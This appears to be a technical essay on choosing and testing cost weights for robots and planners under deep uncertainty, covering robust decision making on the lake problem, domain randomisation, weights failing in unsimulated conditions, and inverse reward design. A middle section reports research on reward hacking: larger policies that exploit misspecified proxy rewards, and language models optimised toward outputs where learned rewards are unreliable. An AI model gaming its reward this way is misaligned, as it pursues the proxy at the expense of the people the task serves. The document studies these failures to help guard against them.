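Researchers who plan water supplies and coastal defences often have several objectives and no reliable probabilities. In robust decision making, they test candidate plans in hundreds or even millions of scenarios and revise the plans that fail. Three extensions use evolutionary algorithms, such as relatives of NSGA-II, to find the candidates:

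- Many-objective robust decision making (MORDM) searches for the best trade-offs in one reference scenario and then tests them in many others.
- Multi-scenario MORDM repeats the search in several scenarios, typically ones in which the first candidates did badly, and then tests all the candidates.
- Many-objective robust optimisation (MORO) runs every candidate in a whole set of scenarios during the search, and optimises a robustness score for each objective.

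After the tests, planners usually look for the combinations of conditions that make a plan fail, a step called scenario discovery.

The candidates are plans or control rules, but they could also be sets of weights. If engineers used MORDM for the speed-picking robot, with the easy floor as the reference scenario, they would get w = 0.5 and then find in the tests that it does badly on the slippery floor. Multi-scenario MORDM would add w = 4. With only one cost to minimise, neither method would produce the compromise of w = 1.78, because it isn't the best weight on either floor. MORO could find w = 1.78 if it used the largest regret as its robustness score.

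A related family of algorithms guards against small errors in the candidate solution itself. *Population-Based Search Method Using Uncertainty-related Pareto Front for Robust Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes an approach that scores each solution by the average result of its neighbours. Applied to weights, this would favour values that still work when slightly off.

### The comparison on the lake problem

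Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared the three methods on the lake problem, a standard test case in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a shallow lake. The pollution level X changes from one year to the next as follows:

X_{t+1} = X_t + a_t + Y_t + X_t^q/(1 + X_t^q) − b·X_t

The town releases an amount a_t of pollution, and a random amount Y_t flows in naturally. The fraction is the pollution that returns from the sediment, and b is the share of its pollution the lake loses each year. Above a critical level, the lake tips into a polluted state from which it can't recover without intervention. The town wants low peak pollution, high economic benefit, few abrupt changes in its releases, and a high chance of staying below the critical level. The uncertain parameters are b, q, the mean and variability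 of the natural inflow, and the rate at which the town discounts future benefits.

Bartholomew and Kwakkel tried three kinds of plan: a fixed schedule of releases, a rule that sets releases ten years at a time based on the state of the lake, and a rule that sets them every year on the same basis. For multi-scenario MORDM, they added four scenarios to the reference scenario. For MORO, they drew 50 scenarios by Latin hypercube sampling and kept them for the whole search. They tested all the candidates in the same 10,000 scenarios and measured robustness as the share of scenarios in which a candidate met a threshold on each objective.

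Each cell below gives the figures for the fixed schedule, the ten-year rule and the yearly rule, in that order. A higher hypervolume means a method's candidates dominate more of the possible results.

| | MORDM | Multi-scenario MORDM | MORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume of robustness scores | 0.044 / 0.010 / 0.153 | 0.064 / 0.142 / 0.216 | 0.058 / 0.122 / 0.190 |
| Candidates found | 90 / 48 / 110 | 291 / 113 / 209 | 7 / 6 / 22 |
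| Candidates that no other method's candidates dominated | 1 / 2 / 6 | 25 / 26 / 58 | 7 / 6 / 22 |
| Hypervolume in the reference scenario | 0.283 / 0.348 / 0.361 | 0.268 / 0.303 / 0.325 | 0.053 / 0.250 / 0.237 |
| Model evaluations per search (millions) | 0.5 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 2.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 15 / 5 / 5 |

Every candidate from MORO stayed on the combined Pareto front for robustness, but at most 28 percent of the candidates from multi-scenario MORDM did. Multi-scenario MORDM still had a slightly higher hypervolume, partly because it produced many more candidates.

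Gaining robustness usually meant giving up performance. In the reference scenario, MORO's candidates did worse than the others, and with the fixed schedule their hypervolume was less than a fifth of MORDM's. There were exceptions, and MORO did best in one of the additional scenarios for the fixed schedule. MORO also needed six to ten times as many model evaluations per search as multi-scenario MORDM. Bartholomew and Kwakkel therefore recommend multi-scenario MORDM in general, and MORO only for fixed plans where robustness clearly matters most.

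A search can overfit even to 50 scenarios. Under the ten-year rule, for example, multi-scenario MORDM did better than MORO on pollution and on staying below the critical level. Bartholomew and Kwakkel think this is probably because the 50 scenarios happened to favour heavier pollution, which proved more dangerous in the 10,000 test scenarios. Those test scenarios came from the same parameter ranges as the 50, so the comparison measures how well each method handles variation the planners had already thought of.

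### Choosing the scenarios, and later work

Multi-scenario MORDM depends on which extra scenarios planners choose. In their earlier study, Eker and Kwakkel used a systematic procedure to choose them for the lake problem. They simulated 500 scenarios under each of five random plans, which gave 2,500 cases, and kept the 206 in which all four outcomes were in the worse half of their range. They then compared about 72 million possible sets of four cases and chose the set whose outcomes were furthest apart.

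Searching in these four scenarios as well as the reference scenario produced more varied and generally more robust plans. But four scenarios picked at random from the 2,500 worked about as well, so in this problem using several scenarios mattered more than choosing them carefully. When Eker and Kwakkel scored robustness by maximum regret, two of the systematic approach's 37 plans were in the better half on all four objectives, a higher proportion than the random approach's two of 53.

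Shavazipour, Kwakkel and Miettinen (2021), in *Multi-scenario multi-objective robust optimization under deep uncertainty*, went further and treated each objective in each scenario as a separate objective, so four objectives in five scenarios became 20. Evolutionary algorithms work poorly with so many objectives, so they used a method related to the Chebyshev rule to search for the Pareto-optimal plan closest to a chosen list of target values. They repeated the search with 50 different lists to get a range of plans.

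They also calculated the best possible result for each objective in each of 1,000 random test scenarios. In 231 of them, no plan could keep the lake below the critical level with the required reliability of more than 95 percent. Their own best plan met this requirement in 76.9 percent of scenarios, practically every scenario where this was possible. Eker and Kwakkel's best plan met it in 63.7 percent. Without the calculation, planners might have kept searching for a plan that met the requirement in the 231 scenarios where none could.

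The failures occurred mainly when the lake lost little of its pollution each year (low b), and none occurred when b was above 0.34. The usual reference scenario has b = 0.42, so a search confined to it never includes a lake that is hard to keep clean.

The search took about 5.7 hours on a laptop with five scenarios and 1.2 hours with the reference scenario alone. Shavazipour and colleagues also tried 9 and 50 scenarios. More scenarios improved robustness on pollution and reliability but reduced it on economic benefit. However, 50 lists of targets were too few to cover a problem with 200 combined objectives.

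They doubt that the lake problem is a good test of these methods, because plans that do well on an objective in one scenario tend to do well on it in the others, so the problem can't show much of the conflict between robustness and performance in a particular scenario. In response, *Interactive multi-scenario multi-objective robust optimization for decision-making under deep uncertainty* (Shavazipour, Kwakkel and Miettinen, 2025) introduced a hypothetical water management problem designed to show this conflict. Its approach also lets decision makers guide the search while it runs. For now, the ranking of the three methods on the lake problem is weak evidence about how they would rank for robot weights.

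### Whether wide ranges make systems timid

A system tuned for a wide range of conditions may be too cautious in ordinary ones. With the worst-case weight of 4, for example, the speed-picking robot takes twice as long as it should to cross an easy floor. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained on widely different dynamics may favor actions that are safe across the whole range, even when the robot it controls is normal. *Physical AI* adds that very broad ranges can make policies cautious without fixing the failures that occur in use.

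Experiments support the objection, but they don't show that narrow ranges are best. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid's error in following its intended forward speed was 0.345 metres per second after training with narrow ranges, 0.201 with intermediate ones and 0.265 with wide ones. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) tested four widths with three learning algorithms. Narrow randomisation often helped policies cope with changed dynamics, but broader randomisation could undo the gains. The best width depended on the task and the algorithm.

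Allowing for uncertainty during training can improve performance when conditions vary. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadcopter learned to balance a pendulum, either with fixed parameters or with its mass, inertia and motor response varying by up to 10 percent. The policy trained with variation earned about 7 percent less reward during training, but 46 percent more in 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters. Its lower training reward may reflect the harder training conditions rather than a more cautious policy.

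Wide randomisation ranges do not always slow a system down. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* reports that policies trained with relatively few parameters randomised over wide ranges performed about as well in simulation as policies trained without randomisation.

When wide ranges do cause timidity, it can be for two reasons. Slow behaviour may be best for the whole range, as it is for the speed-picking robot under the worst-case criterion, or the variety may make the task too hard to learn properly. Automatic domain randomisation addresses the learning problem. As *Physical AI* explains, it starts with narrow ranges and widens each one once the policy performs well enough. This can't help the speed-picking robot, because widening the range gradually doesn't change the best weight for the final range.

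Better information about its floor would help that robot. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the important dynamics as accurately as is practical and randomising only what remains uncertain. If engineers can establish that k is between 0.05 and 0.1, the worst-case weight falls from 4 to 1, and the extra cost on the easy floor falls from 0.625 to about 0.07. The narrower range is safe only while the measurements still apply.

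Engineers can also start by setting the largest loss of performance they will accept. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* discusses inverse robustness, which means finding the largest range of conditions that a design can cover within such a limit. If the robot's owners accept a loss of at most 0.25 on the easy floor, its speed there can't fall below about 0.65. That speed is best for k = 0.18, so the owners know that the worst-case criterion can cover floors up to that value but not the slippery one at 0.4.

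Another way to avoid needless caution is to postpone some decisions. In *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making*, Shavazipour and Stewart (2023) propose choosing an initial decision that suits all scenarios, and later decisions for each scenario that might occur. The initial decision then doesn't have to include every precaution.

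*Using Direct Policy Search to Identify Robust Strategies* (Garner and Keller, 2018) tests a similar idea on a Dutch dike over 300 years. A fixed schedule needs 300 numbers, one for each year's increase in height. The alternative is a rule with 10 numbers, which raises the dike when the water comes within a safety margin of the top. The margin depends on how fast the water has risen over the past 30 years and how much it has fluctuated. Across 100,000 sampled futures, such rules achieved better combinations of building cost and flood damage than fixed schedules, and the search took less computation.

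On the lake problem, too, rules that responded to the state of the lake were more robust than fixed schedules. However, Bartholomew and Kwakkel found that these rules didn't clearly reduce the performance given up for robustness in individual scenarios. Such rules also respond only to what their designers chose to measure. The dike rule uses water levels and the height of the dike, so it would not react if the dike were eroding from within.

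## How tuned weights fail in conditions the simulator never covered

A robot in use will eventually meet something that no simulated run contained, however widely engineers sample disturbances. Whether its weights then fail depends on what determined them in the simulator. Some weights reflect a fact about the simulated world that no longer holds, and others were never really tested.

### Weights that absorb a disturbance

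The weight for the robot that chooses its speed was the severity of a failure times the floor's failure rate, or 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. That weight becomes outdated if failures become more frequent or more severe. For example, if the simulated robot falls on carpet and the real one falls on concrete, where each fall has a severity of 20, the right weight doubles to 1, even though the real robot falls no more often at a given speed.

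A walking robot shows the same effect. A year before the study with 50 random pushes, Yeganegi, Khadiv and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Humanoid Locomotion Using Trajectory Optimization and Sample-Efficient Learning*, tuned a planner for a simulated humanoid that had to walk at 1 metre per second. The planner's cost had three weights:

- α, on the deviation from the desired speed.
- β, on the distance between the centre of the foot and the point where the pressure under it is centred.
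- γ, on the amount of friction the planned steps need.

The planner also had hard limits. It had to keep the pressure within the supporting foot, and its steps could not require a friction coefficient above 0.4, the value it assumed for the floor.

With α at 1 and the other weights at zero, the robot walked well until a sideways push of 60 newtons made it fall. Raising β to 70 moved the planned pressure from the edge of the foot to the middle, and the robot withstood the push. Yeganegi and colleagues then lowered the floor's friction coefficient to 0.15 but left the planner's assumed value at 0.4. The planned steps needed about 0.3, within the planner's limit but more than the floor could provide, so the robot slipped and fell. When the researchers raised γ from 0 to 30, the planner chose shorter, slower steps and the robot stayed upright.

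The error was in the friction limit, and the weight compensated for it. An engineer who knew the floor's friction might have corrected the limit instead, though the study doesn't report a run with that correction. A γ of 30 would also slow the robot on floors with good friction, where the extra caution is unnecessary.

Yeganegi and colleagues next used Bayesian optimisation to search for β and γ between 0 and 1000, with α fixed at 1. They repeated the search under four sets of conditions:

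| Simulated conditions | Best β (foot pressure) | Best γ (friction) | Candidates tried to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| Pushes of 50 to 75 newtons | 149.63 | 96.94 | 21 |
| Friction of 0.1 | 0 | 120.05 | 75 |
| The same pushes and friction of 0.15 | 77.23 | 426.83 | 25 |

An engineer who had tuned the weights for pushes and for slippery floors separately couldn't work out the best weights for both together from those results, and would have had to search again. With pushes on a slippery floor, the best γ was more than three times as high as with either disturbance alone, while the best β was about half its value for pushes alone.

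The exact numbers are less reliable, because each pair comes from one search, and in the later study with 50 pushes, two very different sets of weights scored almost equally well. Yeganegi and colleagues also don't report how each pair performed under the other three sets of conditions, which would have shown how much the differences matter.

### Weights that the simulator cannot determine

In the search without disturbances, β and γ fell from 1000 to 0 because caution slowed the robot and brought no benefit. The result was clear but wrong for a robot that might be pushed. In other cases, the simulator provides no basis for choosing a weight, because every value produces the same behaviour.

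A tuned weight can fail in new conditions if its objective never varied in the simulator. Suppose a delivery robot adds each route's time in seconds to w times its noise in decibels, then picks the route with the lowest total. In the simulator, every route produces 40 decibels. The direct route takes 60 seconds and the detour takes 70, so the direct route's total is 10 lower for any value of w. A search would give w = 0.1 and w = 5 the same score, and the value it returned would depend on where it started.

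In the real hospital, the direct route has a tiled floor and produces 60 decibels. Its total is now 60 + 60w, compared with 70 + 40w for the detour. The robot takes the direct route if w is below 0.5 and the detour if it is above. The arbitrary value left over from the search now decides whether the robot disturbs the patients. (The well-known example of a robot that first meets lava after training has the same structure.)

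Even perfect knowledge of an expert's behaviour may not determine the weights. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, infer a cost function from an expert controller's behaviour. They note that infinitely many cost functions can explain the same behaviour, which is always the case when a linear system has fewer control inputs than state variables. These cost functions lead to the same controller for the system the expert controlled, but they may lead to different controllers once that system changes.

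A simulator also can't separate two objectives that always rise and fall together. Suppose a robot drives along a 16-metre corridor, and any bump has a force of 2 newtons for each metre per second of speed. The people affected consider each newton as bad as 2 extra seconds of travel time. At speed v, the true penalty in seconds is 16/v + 4v, which is lowest at v = 2 metres per second.

The planner could reproduce this cost with either a weight of 4 on speed or a weight of 2 on force, and none on the other. Both give a speed of 2 metres per second and a cost of 16 in every simulated run. The obstacles in the real building are harder, so the force is 8 newtons for each metre per second. With the weight on force, the planner slows to 1 metre per second and has a cost of 32, the lowest possible. With the weight on speed, it still drives at 2 metres per second and has a cost of 40.

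More runs in the same simulator would not reveal the difference. The engineers would have to simulate both soft and hard obstacles, so that force varied while speed stayed the same.

### When the same weights buy a different trade

Well-determined weights can still give an unwelcome result if the Pareto front changes shape. Suppose a system's best achievable scores for speed and safety form a quarter circle with a radius of 10. Equal weights give a score of 7.07 on both. In a harder environment, the best possible safety score falls to 5 while the best possible speed score stays at 10, so the front becomes a quarter ellipse. Equal weights now give 8.94 for speed and 2.24 for safety.

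The best possible safety score fell by half, but the system's actual safety score fell by 68 percent. Each gain in safety now requires a larger loss of speed, so the same weights produce less safety. As with the cleaning robot's near-collisions, this result is right only if the weights reflect what people want. If an engineer chose the weights because the result looked balanced in simulation, the weights need to change. Doubling the weight on safety would give scores of 7.07 for speed and 3.54 for safety, each again 71 percent of the best possible.

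Teoh and colleagues tested how well current algorithms perform when the front differs between environments. They ran eight multi-objective algorithms across six simulated domains, with five training runs per combination, though not every algorithm suited every domain. They used domain randomisation during training, varying properties such as gravity, friction or the masses of a robot's parts. They then tested each trained system, which they call a generalist, in several fixed environments.

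For every test environment, they compared the generalist's Pareto front with the best known front, which can be assembled from the results of specialists trained only in that environment. They rescaled each objective from 0 to 1 and divided the generalist's hypervolume by that of the best known front. A ratio of 1 means the generalist did as well as the best known front.

The table gives the ratio for the best algorithm in each domain, averaged over the middle half of the runs. The last column instead gives the average utility for users with random linear weights, also as a share of what the best known front offers.

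| Domain | Objectives | What varied | Hypervolume ratio | Utility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Landing, stability, fuel for two kinds of engine | Gravity, wind, turbulence, engine power, starting position | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Speed, torso height, energy | Masses, joint damping, friction | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Humanoid | Speed, energy | Masses, joint damping | 0.41 | 0.56 |
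| Lava grid | Avoiding lava, saving time | Layout, value of each goal | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Half-cheetah (two-legged runner) | Speed, energy | Masses, friction | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Super Mario Bros. | Progress, coins, game score | Stage of the game | 0.07 | 0.47 |

The hypervolume ratios may make the algorithms' behaviour look worse than it is, because shortfalls on several objectives multiply. For example, a single policy that reached 82 percent of the best value on each of three objectives would have a ratio of about 0.55. Which domains appear hardest also depends on the measure. Still, no algorithm came close to 1 on either measure in any domain.

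Much of this shortfall comes from the policies rather than the weights. In one lava grid, a specialist followed the best routes, while the generalist wandered at random until it ran into the goals. Teoh and colleagues also point to a problem with the archives where many algorithms store their best policies. Suppose one policy scores (8, 8) in an easy environment and another scores (3, 3) in a hard one. The archive discards the second as dominated, even if the first would score only (1, 1) in the hard environment. The algorithm therefore tends to keep policies that suit easy conditions.

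The hopper gives the most direct evidence about weights. Its standard reward is a fixed sum of 1.5 times forward speed, a small term for control effort and a bonus for not falling. Teoh and colleagues trained a single-objective algorithm on this sum and multi-objective algorithms on the separate objectives. They then scored all the policies with the standard sum in six test environments. Several multi-objective algorithms clearly outperformed the single-objective one, even though it had been trained to maximise that sum.

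The weights that produced the best policy differed between environments. On the normal floor, these weights favoured speed, and the hopper leaned forward to cover more ground. On a slippery floor, where leaning forward is dangerous, they balanced speed with torso height, so the hopper stayed upright. In the hardest environment, with a slippery floor, unbalanced body masses and loose joints, they emphasised height and low control effort. The measure of performance was the same in every environment, so these were tuning weights.

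Teoh and colleagues found the best weights by trying many policies in each test environment and picking the one that scored highest. They gave the single-objective algorithm the same number of attempts, which makes the comparison fairer. But an engineer who doesn't know what floor the robot will meet can't choose weights this way, so the result shows that suitable weights existed but not that anyone could have identified them beforehand.

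The hopper results show that the best weights can vary a lot even within the range that a simulator covers, but they don't measure what happens outside it. Where possible, Teoh and colleagues took their test settings from the edges of the training ranges, so the hopper had trained on slippery floors too. The only stage they left out of training was one from Super Mario Bros. It looks similar to three of the training stages, and all the algorithms they tested on it scored close to zero.

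### Objectives that nobody included

No choice of weights helps if the relevant objective is missing. Suppose a delivery robot is scored only on travel time and how hard it bumps into things. The main corridor takes 80 seconds and a shortcut through a ward takes 60, with the same force on both routes. Any positive weight on time makes the robot take the shortcut and wake the patients. If the ward's doors were always shut in the simulator, the engineers would have had no reason to notice that the score left out patients' sleep.

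A change in the system can also require a new term in the cost function. A standard quadratic cost has one set of weights on the system's state and another on the control inputs. Nguyen and Dao prove that some controllers that keep a linear system stable are not optimal for any cost of this form. Each of them is optimal for some quadratic cost that also includes a term multiplying states by inputs.

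The method was tested on a simulated power system whose dynamics differed from the expert's. With the additional term, it matched the target controller to within about two millionths, whereas an older method without the term was off by 10.8. The older method was also off by 0.74 when the two systems were identical, so the missing term may not explain the whole gap.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) compared wrong weights with other mistakes in a reward. They wrote nine proxy rewards, which stand in for what the designer really wants, for simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Four of the proxies measured the right things but gave one of them too little weight, which Pan and colleagues call misweighting. The other five replaced an objective, left one out, added one or measured one in only part of the environment.

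Pan and colleagues trained larger and larger neural networks on each proxy and checked whether the true reward fell as the networks grew. It fell for one of the four misweighted proxies, the one that penalized lane changes too little, and for four of the other five. This suggests that leaving out an objective is often worse than weighting it badly, but nine cases are too few to be sure. The count also depends on how the agent gets stronger. In the Atari game, larger networks did not lower the true reward with the misweighted proxy, but longer training eventually did.

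In the epidemic simulation, the proxy included infections and the severity of restrictions but left out another objective, political cost. A larger network learned to impose strict rules early, which kept both average restrictions and hospital use low. But it imposed them when the public could see few signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues expect to cause unrest.

In the traffic simulation, one proxy measured average speed instead of commuting time. Small neural networks let cars merge onto the highway. Larger ones kept the cars they controlled stopped on the ramp, because traffic on the main road moved faster without them, but the people in those cars never reached their destinations. The behaviour changed suddenly as the networks got larger, so it was hard to predict from the results of smaller ones.

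### Better optimisation as a source of new conditions

Pan and colleagues enlarged the policy networks but kept the simulated roads and epidemic the same. The stronger policies still reached situations that weaker ones had rarely encountered, and the proxy reward ranked those situations badly. A weight tuned with a weak policy may therefore be wrong for a stronger one, even in the same simulator.

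*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in language models. Strong optimisation moves a model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to build the reward, and the reward is least reliable for those outputs.

A low average error can hide a large error in a rare situation. Suppose a learned reward is exact except in one situation, which it overrates by 10 points. If that situation makes up one in a thousand test cases, the average error is only 0.01, but a policy that learns to always bring it about will be overrated by 10 points every time. If the situation makes up only one in ten thousand cases, the same average error could hide a mistake of 100 points.

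Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove this more generally in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. If a learned reward's expected error on test data is low enough, the resulting policy is guaranteed to have low regret, even in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, the policy can still have high regret under some realistic data distributions. In the example, an average error below 0.001 would limit the mistake to 1 point if the situation made up one in a thousand cases, but not if it were rarer.

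Fluri and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the shift caused by optimising the policy. They also show that similar problems remain with regularisation techniques such as those used to train language models on human feedback. Their results are about learned rewards, but hand-tuned weights probably have a similar weakness. A good average over 50 simulated pushes is weak evidence about behaviour that rarely occurred in those runs.

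### Evidence that weights can carry over

A cost can also remain useful well beyond the conditions that produced it. In another part of their study, Nguyen and Dao looked for a single cost that would work across many altered versions of the power system. The system has three state variables: valve position, generator mechanical power, and frequency. The expert's own cost gives each a weight of 1.

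During the search, Nguyen and Dao altered the system with random perturbations with a standard deviation of 1.0. For each altered system, they computed the best controller for the candidate cost function, compared its behaviour with the expert's, and adjusted the cost function to reduce the average difference. The final weights were about 3.1 on the valve, 1.2 on mechanical power and 7.5 on frequency, plus terms linking the states to the control input. These are tuning weights because the goal was to reproduce the expert's behaviour rather than the expert's values.

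They then tested the learned cost with perturbations of 1.0, 2.5 and 5.5, the largest of which was more than five times as large as those in the search. At all three sizes, the responses varied less from one altered system to another than with the expert's own cost. The average response was slightly further from the target than with the expert's cost at 1.0, and about as close at 2.5 and 5.5.

This is good evidence that tuned weights need not fail as soon as conditions leave the sampled range. But the test was favourable to the weights. It used a small linear system in simulation, and the perturbations grew larger but stayed the same kind. They also acted through the same channel as the control input, so a controller that knew the perturbation could cancel it exactly. Nguyen and Dao's method computes a new controller for each altered system, so the cost function carried over, not a fixed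 policy.

*Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a single flight-control policy trained for drones that weigh between 20 grams and 2 kilograms and differ in their motors and rotor placement. The reward combines terms for position, heading, speed, rotation and smooth motor commands, with a fixed penalty for a crash. Some weights increase near the target, where the speed term counts up to 5 times as much as it does far away, and the rotation term up to 17 times as much.

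The policy also receives a description of the drone, including how each motor's thrust affects the drone's acceleration. To prepare for real flights, Konstantaropoulos and colleagues added sensor noise and delayed state estimates to training. The policy then flew three very different six-rotor drones without further training.

One reward function can thus serve very different machines, at least if the policy has information about which machine it is controlling. The flights tested the policy rather than comparing weights, so they don't show that the weights were the best ones for each drone. The noise and delays also made the simulator more like real flight, so the drones' success is only weak evidence about conditions that nobody anticipated.

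### Telling a wrong weight from a poor policy

A robot that does badly in new conditions may have the wrong weights, or it may have the right weights and a policy that no longer pursues them well. Engineers can find out which with three measurements in the new conditions, all scored on the same yardstick:

1. Run the existing system unchanged.
2. Keep the old weights, but retrain the policy in the new conditions or correct the planner's model of them.
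3. Search for new weights in the new conditions, and retrain the policy with those.

Any improvement from the first measurement to the second is due to the policy or the model, and any further improvement from the second to the third is due to the weights.

The speed-picking robot shows why the second measurement matters. Its planner can have either the tuned speed penalty of 0.5 or an explicit failure term, with a preference weight of 10 and an assumed failure rate of k = 0.05. On the slippery floor, the costs are:

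| Measurement on the slippery floor | Planner with a fixed speed penalty | Planner with an explicit failure term |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged system | 5 | 5 |
| Old weights, corrected model | 5 | 3 |
| New weights, corrected model | 3 | 3 |

The first planner needs a new weight because it has no failure rate to correct, while the second needs only a new estimate of k. An engineer who made only the first and third measurements would see the same improvement in both planners and might blame the weights in both cases.

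New weights can also hide a faulty model, as they did when a higher γ made up for the walking planner's wrong friction limit. Trying the new weights with the old policy or model is therefore also worthwhile, if the system accepts weights as an input. For the walking robot, no trial corrected the friction limit and left γ at 0. If the robot had stayed upright in such a trial, the original weights would have been adequate.

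Each study so far has made only some of these comparisons. Teoh and colleagues' hypervolume ratios compare a generalist with specialists across all weights at once, so they mainly measure policy failure. Their hopper results, obtained by changing the weights without retraining, show that the weights mattered but not whether a better policy could have adapted with the original reward. Xie and colleagues made only the second measurement in their quadcopter experiment. The InterEvolve experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the reward, because the controller stayed fixed while people adapted the reward programs to each new object.

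The comparison needs repeated training runs because two runs with identical weights can give different results. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two averages of four runs has a standard error of about 0.21, so an apparent gain of 0.2 from new weights could easily be due to chance. As with any search, engineers should also score the new weights on runs that were not used to choose them.

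Retraining on the real system is often too slow or dangerous, but engineers can approximate the experiment with a second simulator. For example, they could tune a walking robot's weights in a simulator without a battery model, then make all three measurements in one where the voltage drops under load. This tests the weights against a mechanism that was absent during tuning, although engineers still have to think of the mechanism before they can simulate it.

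## Inferring what the designer wanted from the weights that worked in training

If a designer tests a robot only on dirt and grass, any weight on lava works equally well, because the robot never has to decide whether to cross it. If the robot later meets lava and takes this weight literally, it may drive into it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the weights it receives as evidence about what its designer wants. This evidence comes only from training, so the robot should remain uncertain about anything that training did not test.

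Sorg and colleagues chose unusual weights to make up for the limits of a simulated bird. Inverse reward design instead addresses the limits of the designer, who may overlook a hazard such as lava. The method assumes only that the chosen weights made the robot behave well in training, so it can use weights that were found by tuning and that nobody would defend as preferences.

### From chosen weights to probable wishes

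Let p be the weights the designer chose, known as the proxy, and let w be a candidate for the weights that express what the designer really wants. A robot that optimises p in the training environment produces certain feature totals φ(p), such as the number of dirt and grass cells it crosses. Judged by w, this behaviour is worth w·φ(p). The central assumption is that designers are more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in training:

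P(p given w) = exp(β·w·φ(p)) / Z(w)

The number β describes how reliable the designer is. If β is zero, the designer picks at random, and if it is very large, the designer nearly always picks one of the best proxies. The normalising term Z(w) is the sum of exp(β·w·φ(q)) over every proxy q the designer could have chosen, and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Bayes' rule turns this around to give the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate w after the designer's choice:

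P(w given p) is proportional to P(w) · exp(β·w·φ(p)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the candidate's probability before anyone knew the choice.

### An example with dirt, grass and lava

Suppose a robot gets a penalty of 1 for each dirt cell it crosses. In training, it can take a direct route over 4 grass cells or a detour over 8 dirt cells. The designer can give grass a penalty of 1, which sends the robot over the grass, or 3, which makes it take the detour. She chooses 3. She hasn't thought about lava, so she leaves its penalty at 0.

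Before her choice, true grass penalties of 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, and so are true lava penalties of −10, 0 and 10. (A negative penalty is a benefit, since an unfamiliar terrain might be valuable.) With β = 0.5, the results for grass are:

| True grass penalty | True cost of the direct route | True cost of the detour | Chance that the designer chooses 3 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
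| 1 | 4 | 8 | 12% | 8% |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 88% | 59% |

Each of the three lava penalties still has a probability of one third. Neither training route contains lava, so the formula multiplies the lava penalty by zero everywhere, including in Z(w). More tests on dirt and grass wouldn't change this, unless the prior linked the lava penalty to the grass penalty.

Everything the robot learns about grass comes from the normalising term. The detour has no grass, so its total penalty is 8 under every candidate, and exp(β·w·φ(p)) is always the same. The candidates differ only in the total penalty they give the route that the designer rejected. If the true grass penalty were 1, she would have rejected a route with a total penalty of 4 in favour of one with a total penalty of 8, which is unlikely.

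In realistic problems Z(w) is hard to compute because there are usually too many possible proxies to list, and the program has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how the robot would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first sums over a random sample of proxies. The second sums over possible routes and raises the sum to the power β, which amounts to treating the designer's choice as β demonstrations of the resulting behaviour. In the example, the second method gives 7, 39 and 54 percent, close to the exact figures. If the weights came from an automated search, the program could also use the candidates from that search, whose behaviour has already been simulated.

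### Planning for the worst plausible weights

The robot now has to choose between a shortcut with 2 dirt cells and 2 lava cells and a detour with 10 dirt cells:

| True lava penalty | Cost of the shortcut | Cost of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −18 | 10 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 22 | 10 |

A robot that takes the designer's weights literally uses a lava penalty of 0 and chooses the shortcut. A robot that minimises the expected cost does the same, because the average lava penalty is also 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the expected reward is equivalent to planning with the average weights, so it ignores the uncertainty. A risk-averse planner compares the worst-case costs, 22 for the shortcut and 10 for the detour, and takes the detour.

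The worst case depends on the zero point of the lava count. Suppose the program records the number of lava cells minus 2, which gives 0 for the shortcut and −2 for the detour. The posterior is the same as before, but the shortcut now has a total penalty of 2 under every candidate, while the detour has a total penalty of 30 if the lava penalty is −10. The planner therefore takes the shortcut through the lava. To prevent this, it has to measure every route relative to some reference behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three references and got the best results with the average behaviour in training. In the example, that behaviour includes no lava, so the detour's lava count returns to 0 and the planner avoids the shortcut.

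They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step was more robust than taking it once for the whole route. They suspect this is because the program works with a limited sample of plausible weights. If it takes the worst case for the whole route, a single set of weights in the sample has to penalize every dangerous terrain.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. They measured how often the robot touched lava under four conditions:

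- **Lava feature.** The robot had a ready-made indicator for each terrain, including lava, but lava never appeared in training.
- **Two sensors.** Both sensors identified the terrain correctly in training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot had no indicator for lava. It received 50 numbers for each cell, with a different typical pattern for each terrain, and its proxy was a linear reward fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
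- **Classifier.** The robot used the same 50 numbers, but first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy gave a weight to each class.

In the first two conditions, robots that used inverse reward design reliably avoided the problems of robots that took the given reward literally. With two sensors, for example, they went to the target that both sensors recognised.

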